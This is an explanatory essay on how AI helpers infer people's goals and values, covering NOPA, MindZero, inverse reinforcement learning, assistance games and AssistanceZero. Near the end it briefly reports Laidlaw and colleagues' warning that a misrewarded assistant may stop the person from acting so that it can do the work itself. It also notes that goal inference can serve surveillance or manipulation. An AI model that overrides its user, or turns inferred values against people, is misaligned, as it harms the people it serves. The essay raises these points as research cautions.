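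The disorder penalty gives the helper a reason to put things back. If it picks up a fork that turns out not to be needed, it returns the fork to where it found it. Removing the penalty led to 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment and a slightly smaller speedup.

NOPA gave the highest speedup of the methods tested, and removing inverse planning made it significantly worse. A helper given the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, an estimate of how much help is possible in this test. One alternative, which looks for actions useful under almost any goal without trying to infer the actual one, helped little.

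The evidence for inverse planning is limited because NOPA predicts the main agent's behaviour with the same kind of planner that controls that agent, so its model of the "person" is close to perfect. BIPaCK had a similar advantage in AGENT. This makes the experiment with human participants important, and its results were encouraging. Ten people did 40 trials, alone or with one of three helpers, and the helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the planner. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly between people and the planner (p = 0.40), but with only ten episodes, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate drop.

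### Training a language model to explain behaviour

NOPA's network learned to propose goals from up to 6,000 simulated episodes with known goals, and no comparable dataset exists for real homes. A language model already contains some knowledge of what people do in kitchens. *AutoToM* (2025) uses one to set up and carry out inverse planning, and revises its model of the agent when the inference is too uncertain. However, such methods need a lot of computation for each inference, which is a drawback when a helper must respond while the main agent is already acting.

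Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, do the expensive part during training instead. The researchers are at Johns Hopkins University, where Shu now works, and Peking University. Their method trains a language model to list possible goals with probabilities, and rewards it when those goals explain what the main agent did. No one has to label the true goals. For goals g with stated probabilities q, the reward is:

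R = Σ q × log[P(actions | g) × P(g)] − Σ q × log q

The first sum rewards putting probability on goals that are plausible and would have made the observed actions likely. The second rewards spreading probability over several goals. Suppose there are two candidate goals, and P(actions | g) × P(g) is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other. Putting all the probability on the better candidate gives a reward of −1.20, and splitting it evenly gives −1.06. The highest possible reward, −0.92, comes from probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which are what Bayes' rule would give. The reward therefore trains the model to approximate inverse planning in a single pass.

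The household version uses no planner, even in training. A much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates how likely each action would be under each goal and how plausible the goal is. The plausibility estimate prevents the smaller model from listing every object in the apartment as part of the goal, which would make any action seem reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero on Online Watch-And-Help. Every model passed its inferred goals to the same helping planner, taken from NOPA, so the differences in speedup come from the goal inferences.

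| Model inferring the goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero (trained from Qwen3-4B) | 19.1% |

These percentages can't be compared with NOPA's results. Zhang and colleagues used 16 test episodes instead of 100 and four task types instead of five, and their agents could not see the whole apartment.

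MindZero did better than Qwen3-235B, the model that scored its guesses in training. Perhaps it is easier to judge whether an action fits a goal than to come up with the right goals. Keeping several possibilities open was also important. A version that gave only its best guess reached 10.3%, and one trained without the second sum in the reward reached 5.2%.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash scored almost the same on the questions in MMToM-QA, at 65.0% and 67.2%, but one was nearly twice as useful as the other when helping. A helper has to make a series of stable inferences about someone's goal, while answering a question takes only one good inference. In a simpler grid world, neither model gave any speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around. MindZero achieved a speedup of 23 to 24.5% there, although unlike the other models it had a hint about the order in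 which the main agent collects objects.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash is dated because OpenAI and Google have since replaced both with stronger models. Both also ran without extended reasoning, because the helper has to respond in real time. A model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, learned to do this from 20 unlabelled episodes, and that result should stay relevant for longer.

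Twelve students at Johns Hopkins then took the main agent's place. MindZero sped them up by an average of 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.24). The averages cover only four tasks, and MindZero's speedup ranged from 7.6% to 37.5% across them, so the study could not have detected such a small difference between the two helpers. The untrained Qwen3-4B gave an average speedup of 2.6%, and on two of the four tasks people were slower with it than on their own.

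## From inferring goals to learning values

A helper that correctly infers that someone is setting the table has still learned very little about her. Shu and colleagues nevertheless connect AGENT to a much larger aim. They write that value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, is essentially about learning parts of intuitive psychology such as preferences, rewards and costs. If so, research on goal inference should advance value learning, in which an AI system learns what people want or value instead of being given a fixed objective. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

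1. What people do reveals their goals.
2. Their goals reveal their values.
3. A helper that knows someone's values will serve them.

### Goals, rewards and assistance

Inverse reinforcement learning is one of two close relatives of inverse planning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function gives a number to every situation or action, so it can express more than a goal from a list can. For example, it can express that someone wants the cup twice as much as the book and dislikes walking. A goal is the simple case in which the reward is 1 once the person reaches it and 0 until then. Later versions mostly drop the assumption of optimal behaviour and use the same exponential rule as inverse planning, including β.

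With both methods the observer only watches, but in an assistance game it also acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced these games under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", in a paper titled *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows the reward function, and the robot has to learn it as they play. Both players receive the same reward.

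This gives the person a reason to teach. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), she may accept a lower reward for a while if that gives the robot more information. Someone setting a table for three might pick up all three forks first, although another order would be quicker, so that the robot can tell how many plates to bring.

| | What it infers | What the observer does |
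|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | A goal, usually from a list | Watches |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A reward function | Watches |
| Assistance game | A reward function that both players share | Acts for the person while learning |

The AGENT and NOPA papers both cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Neither cites Ng and Russell, though AGENT cites two later papers on inverse reinforcement learning. NOPA is close to an assistance game because its helper acts while still inferring the goal, but the planner that simulates the person never acts to teach the helper.

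### Does behaviour reveal goals?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

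The corridor with the cup on the left and the book on the right shows how this happens. Someone who wants the cup steps left with probability 0.88 if β = 1. Now suppose that β = −1, which describes a person who reliably picks her worse actions, and that she wants the book. A step left is worth −1 to her and a step right +1, so the probability that she steps left is

e^(−1 × −1) / (e^(−1 × −1) + e^(−1 × 1)) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻¹) = 0.88

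The hypotheses "wants the cup, β = 1" and "wants the book, β = −1" give the same probability to this step and every later one, so an observer who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after a thousand steps.

Watching her in other settings doesn't show which explanation is right. If the cup and the book change places, both explanations predict a step to the right. If someone takes the book away, "wants to avoid the cup, β = −1" fits just as well as "wants the cup, β = 1". Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best.

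The backwards planner is hard to rule out as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and reversing both adds little more than two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that she wants nothing at all and just happens to act this way. The sensible explanation has to include real human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change what people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. They argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, though it is hard to think of one in which minus signs would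 add much to the program's length.

The obvious reply is to assume that β is positive, as everyone who uses inverse planning in practice does. This rules out the backwards book-lover. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that observers need some such assumption. People often agree about each other's aims, so they must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour that they did not get from observation alone. The result therefore shows that machines' inferences about goals depend on what someone has built in about human rationality, not that machines can't infer goals.

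When those assumptions are wrong, the observer can become confident in the wrong goal. Suppose she wants the book every morning but starts to the left out of habit before correcting herself, and the observer sees only her first step on four mornings. With β = 1, the observer treats the four slips as independent accidents and ends up with odds of about 3,000 to one that she wants the cup.

### Inferring goals from plans that fail

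A better observer would model how people go wrong as well as how often. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modeled one kind of mistake, failing to think far enough ahead. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab partly funded the work.

In their model, an agent searches for a plan until its search budget, which varies at random, runs out. It then acts on the partial plan it has found, and plans again when it reaches the end or something unexpected happens. The observer's program keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent's actions have reached the end of it, and gives more weight to hypotheses that match what the agent did. This saves a great deal of computation because the program doesn't have to work out the best way to reach every goal in advance.

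One test uses a maze with three gems, locked doors, and keys that each work once. In one episode, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it nearer to the blue gem, when it should have collected two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but the program still infers that the blue gem was the agent's goal.

Across ten episodes, six of them with poor or failed plans, the program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the judgements of eight people. A version of inverse reinforcement learning that treats mistakes as random slips reached only 0.51, although it was given the agents' paths in advance. It did badly when agents turned back, for example to fetch a key. People find this very informative, but it has little effect on the method's estimates because an agent that slips at random is fairly likely to undo a step for no reason.

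The difference in accuracy was less clear. In a larger set of maze episodes, the program ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the episode, compared with 44% for the version with advance access. After three quarters, the version with advance access was slightly ahead, at 80% to 74%. Modelling limited planning seems to help most when there is little evidence, which is also when a correct inference is most useful to a helper.

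The program had to choose from a list of 3 to 20 possible goals, depending on the test. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes the need for a list. In one game, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell words. When the agent places "i" on "n", the program proposes "pink" as the goal and then tests that proposal with inverse planning, much as in NOPA.

Limited planning is an example of resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways of saving mental effort. Habits, for instance, reduce the need to plan. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that assuming resource rationality might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since it favours explanations in which people are trying to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but thought them extremely difficult to put into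 practice. Resource rationality is also an assumption about what counts as reasonable, though a more realistic one than a fixed β.

Some people have a good plan but struggle to carry it out. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *HelpMeOut* that household benchmarks, including Watch-And-Help, assume people do their tasks correctly. In their example, a woman with a cognitive impairment makes instant coffee, never stirs it, and picks up a fork to add the sugar. NOPA's strict filter could rule out coffee as her goal because of the fork, just when she needs help.

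HelpMeOut therefore tells the AI system what the task is and tests whether it can detect if, when and how the person is going wrong. Its 20,000 simulated episodes cover nine kinds of error taken from clinical research. On a subset of 60 episodes, human observers raised their first alarm at exactly the right step in 73% of episodes with errors, and raised false alarms in 17% of correct episodes. The larger language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 42–50% and 30–77% on the same measures with reasoning turned on, though newer models may do better. All of these models had been told the task, so a system can know what a person is trying to do and still fail to notice that they are going wrong.

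### From a laid table to the reasons for laying it

Even if the helper correctly infers that she wants two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table, it hasn't inferred why. She may be expecting a friend she wants to impress, or she may have promised herself to stop eating at her desk. The reason matters if the only clean plates are paper ones, but the list of goal predicates doesn't include it.

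Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, beauty or health. A preference only ranks one option above another, so an observer who has learned only the rankings is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. With the paper plates, she might consider how welcoming they look and how much washing-up they save before forming a preference.

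Sometimes people can't weigh one option against another. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good, and a reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a single number. Standard reward functions also have trouble with promises because they score only the current situation and action, and two plates on a table look the same whether or not someone promised to put them there.

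They conclude that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate norms suited to its role, and that the system should follow those norms instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. For example, a good assistant in a shared flat might refuse to throw out one resident's books, even if it had clearly inferred that another resident wanted them gone.

A defender of assistance games could answer part of this. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) define the hidden part of the reward so that it can represent "any information that encodes the shared goal or task", which in principle could include promises, reasons and norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves see much in favour of treating values as features of a reward function, although they think it isn't quite enough. They also say an AI system could in principle infer values by running their three stages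 backwards, which would extend inverse planning rather than replace it.

The harder problem is that people can lay a table the same way for many different reasons, so watching someone do it gives little evidence of which reason is hers, even if the observer has a perfect model of her rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest drawing on language models, which have learned from text roughly how people use words like "helpful". A helper could also ask her why.

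### Helping, hindering and the sign of one number

A system could learn exactly what someone values and use it against her. In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, gave a formula that makes this plain. An agent with a social goal has a reward that depends on another agent's reward:

social agent's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − (cost of own action)

The number ρ measures how much the agent cares about the other agent's reward, and its sign determines whether the agent wants to raise or lower that reward. Suppose that moving a boulder out of the other agent's way lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's expected reward by 2. With ρ = 1, moving it is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent does it. With ρ = −1, moving it is worth −2 − 1 = −3, so the agent leaves the boulder alone. If the agent could instead push the boulder into the other's path, lowering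 the other's expected reward by 2 and its own by 1, the push would be worth −3 with ρ = 1 and 1 with ρ = −1. An agent with either value of ρ needs the same estimate of what the other agent wants.

Ullman and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Twenty adults watched clips of a large and a small agent in a maze and judged whether the large one wanted a flower, wanted a tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. Inverse planning with this formula correlated with their judgements at 0.83 overall, compared with 0.77 for a model based on visual cues such as distance and movement. The gap was much wider for telling helping from hindering (0.73 against 0.44), where the same push can be either, depending on the small agent's goal.

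People also inferred helping more readily than the model did. In one clip, the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards a flower it had almost reached. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small agent would probably have got there anyway and the push took effort.

A robotics study that the lab helped fund, *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (2021) by Ravi Tejwani, Tianmin Shu and others, also defines social goals as rewards that depend on another agent's reward. Inferring an agent's goal does not determine whether the system will help that agent. In one of the tests that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in 2020, the system infers which servers an attacker is after, and the natural use of that inference is to stop the attacker. They warn that governments, militaries and the security industry will very likely adopt mature versions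 of such technology for surveillance or manipulation.

Assistance games avoid the problem by definition, since both players have the same reward. But someone still has to train the assistant on that shared reward, and small departures from it matter. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own useful actions, to give it a clearer learning signal. They point out that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

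### Assistance games at a larger scale

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten or fewer possible rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible rewards in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to the blocks earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

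A standard reinforcement learning method did badly because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. During training, a search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

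Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, which the Watch-And-Help helpers didn't do. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

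Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of the person to train the assistant, and the usual assumption that people are noisily rational worked poorly. A simulated person trained on that assumption finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%, and the simulation predicted their actions badly. The best training partner combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people, and finished 44%.

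Recordings are a promising way to replace guesses about β with evidence. But the researchers knew what the five people were trying to build, because they had supplied the blueprints. They could therefore tell a mistake from an unusual design. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a written task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. This might well produce assistants that ask better questions, but it also starts from goals that someone has already written down.
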